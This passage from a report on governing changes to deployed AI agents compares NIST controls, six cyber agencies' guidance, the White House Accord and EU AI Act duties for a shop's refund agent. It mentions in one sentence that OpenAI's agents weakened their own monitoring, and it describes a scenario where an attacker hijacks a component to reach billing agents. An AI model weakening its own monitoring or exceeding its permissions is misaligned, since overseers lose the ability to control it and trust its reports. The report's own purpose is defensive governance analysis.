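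| Access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Define, document, approve and enforce limits on who can make changes | Only the release system can load new instructions |
| Authenticator management (IA-5) | Check who receives a credential, protect it, replace it on a schedule or after set events, and have procedures for lost, stolen and revoked ones | The shop replaces the payment token when it retires a version |

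Optional additions to these and related controls include testing a change before making it final, requiring two people to authorise it, and keeping earlier configurations for rollback.

The third control would have helped most with the unreviewed edits to Grok's prompt. CM-5 requires an organisation to enforce the restriction, so a written rule that employees should ask first wouldn't meet it.

CM-3 begins by leaving each organisation to decide which types of change to control, and this is its weak point for agents. The catalogue predates today's agents, so an organisation could apply it carefully to code and servers but leave out prompts, memories and tool descriptions on other companies' servers, and its auditors might find nothing wrong. The organisation would have to add those items to its list of controlled changes itself.

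### What NIST has published for agents

NIST plans to fill this gap with overlays, which adapt the catalogue's controls to particular kinds of system. Its January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists five volumes, the last on single and multiple agents. NIST intended to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027. The project's web page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The page, last updated on 20 October, includes a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

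A second project, on agents' identities, belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. It began with the paper by Booth and colleagues, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* from Identiverse. In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments and invited more. The NCCoE was then still deciding whether to build a demonstration.

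Booth and colleagues name some existing standards that the project might use. One, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, automates creating, updating and removing identities across several systems. The shop might use it to retire an old version of the agent from its payment, email and order systems in one operation. Another, Next Generation Access Control, supports policies that update in response to events, such as an agent gaining a tool.

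The first stage of the project will focus on agents used inside organisations, such as those that manage staff calendars, analyse security data or release software. Agents that deal with the public may not be covered until a later stage. The refund agent reads messages from strangers, so it might not fit the first examples, even though the shop controls both the agent and the systems it uses.

### Guidance from six cyber agencies

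The most detailed official guidance on agents so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of the American agencies, CISA (2026), announced the guidance's release on 1 May.

On changes, the agencies recommend that an organisation:

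- Restrict an agent to approved tools and approved versions of them, and verify these regularly.
- Keep a registry of agents, compare it from time to time with the agents that are actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it.
- Evaluate agents under different conditions, including after changes to their tools, models and access to resources.
- Begin with limited access and autonomy, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce them.
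- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and keep them from writing to the logs that record what they do.

They also recommend that the system automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The people who design or run the system should decide, without input from the agent, when a person must approve an action.

The agencies prefer credentials that expire when a job is complete, along with fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Agents should also attest that they are running the expected, unmodified code. For recovery, the agencies call for version control and a way to return to behaviour known to be good.

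One of the guide's invented scenarios is close to the refund agent. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support requests and adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on earlier permission decisions, so it can use account functions that should need a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those handling billing and refunds. The agencies blame permissions that the organisation checked only at startup, the problem that Shajari's authority epochs address.

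The guide is less useful to someone who has to approve a specific change. It has no procedure for comparing an old version with a new one, and it doesn't specify who should approve the difference or how good the test results must be. Its advice on credentials could shorten the time a stolen key works, but it doesn't include a test that the old key has stopped working. It also gives no evidence about which of its recommendations prevent the most harm.

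The agencies are more cautious than many businesses. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritise being able to reverse mistakes over efficiency until security practices mature. Their guide also describes approvals for high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

The Australian government also has a standard for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* requires ways to stop an agent quickly, roll it back and restore the last known safe state. It also covers retiring an agent securely, because an agent that nobody shuts down properly may keep its access and go on acting.

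### The White House Accord

The newest American commitments cover the companies that make the models. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord has four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results.

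Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates with the US administration on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
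| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. They should keep operating after a company releases a new version, and the internal team might notice if an agent weakened its own monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did. But neither Reuters nor the law firms that summarised the accord mention any duty to test or approve changes to a deployed agent, tell customers about them, or be able to undo them. An auditor could ask about these things, but nothing published so far requires auditors to.

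The accord is also voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry. President Trump called it "morally binding".

### How organisations handle agents' credentials

Responses to the NCCoE project suggest that many organisations don't follow rules about credentials. In a blog post on agent identity, based on those responses and on discussions with people who work on agents, NIST found that people commonly give agents their personal or work passwords, and that long-lived keys are often the quickest way to get an agent working. Those keys end up unprotected in settings files and logs. Other organisations run an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

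Sharing a password makes later changes harder. If an employee at the shop had set up the refund agent with their own login, nobody could tell from the log which refunds were the agent's and which were the employee's. The shop couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the employee. When the employee left, the agent would stop working, or it might keep working if nobody remembered to close the account.

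NIST's account gives no percentages, so it can't show how common these habits are. People who respond to such a consultation aren't a random sample, and some have something to sell. Several comments under the post promote the commenter's own identity product. Surveys by security software companies need the same caution, since high figures for bad practice help sell their products. Even so, the pattern NIST describes is plausible, because long-lived keys were also behind the theft of Cline's publishing rights and the attacks that followed the Trivy breach.

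### Which rules apply to the refund agent

The shop wants to raise the refund limit to $250 and add the tool that changes delivery addresses. If it sells to customers in the EU, the following rules could affect it.

| Rule | Must the shop follow it? | What it would mean for the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include refunds | No conformity assessment, and so no test for substantial modification |
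| AI Act, transparency | Yes, if the shop counts as the agent's provider | The new version must still tell customers that they are dealing with AI |
| FDA guidance | No | The shop could copy the idea of a plan |
| SP 800-53 | Only if a contract requires it | Approval, impact analysis and restricted access before release |
| Six agencies' guidance | No | An approved list of tool versions, short-lived credentials, and human approval for high-impact actions |
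| White House Accord | No | It may affect the company that supplies the model |

The AI Act's entry on credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so the agent's fraud checks probably don't make it high-risk either. But the shop should check the list again whenever it gives the agent a new job because, as the instalment example shows, a capability that a developer can add in an afternoon could move the agent into the high-risk class.

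The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot is already in force. Tech Jacks Solutions, writing before the EU adopted the Omnibus, gave its start date as 2 August 2026, and the new dates in AKOS's list don't postpone it. Under those dates, older systems have until 2 December 2026 to meet the act's separate requirement that providers mark generated content in a form that machines can detect. That requirement probably covers the emails the agent writes.

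A small change could break the first duty by accident. Suppose the disclosure is a sentence in the agent's instructions, and a developer deletes it while shortening the agent's replies. The refunds would still be correct and the agent would have no new authority, so checking refunds and comparing policies would both miss the deletion. The shop should use ordinary code to add the disclosure to every reply, or require each new version to pass a test that its replies include it.

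General law also covers the shop, whichever AI rules apply. The shop has the same duties to refund customers and protect their personal data whether an employee or an agent handles the claim. The payment service can set its own conditions, and it probably has the most practical power over the shop of any outsider because it can refuse to issue a token.

The address tool would need the most care under the six agencies' guidance. They want a person to approve high-impact actions, and they class actions by possible impact, likelihood and reversibility, which makes address changes harder to treat as low-risk. Refunds up to $250 with a daily cap are easier to justify as low-risk, though the agent's access to customers' names, addresses and orders makes it hard to call the task non-sensitive. A shop that followed the guidance strictly might let the agent draft address changes and have an employee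 confirm each one.
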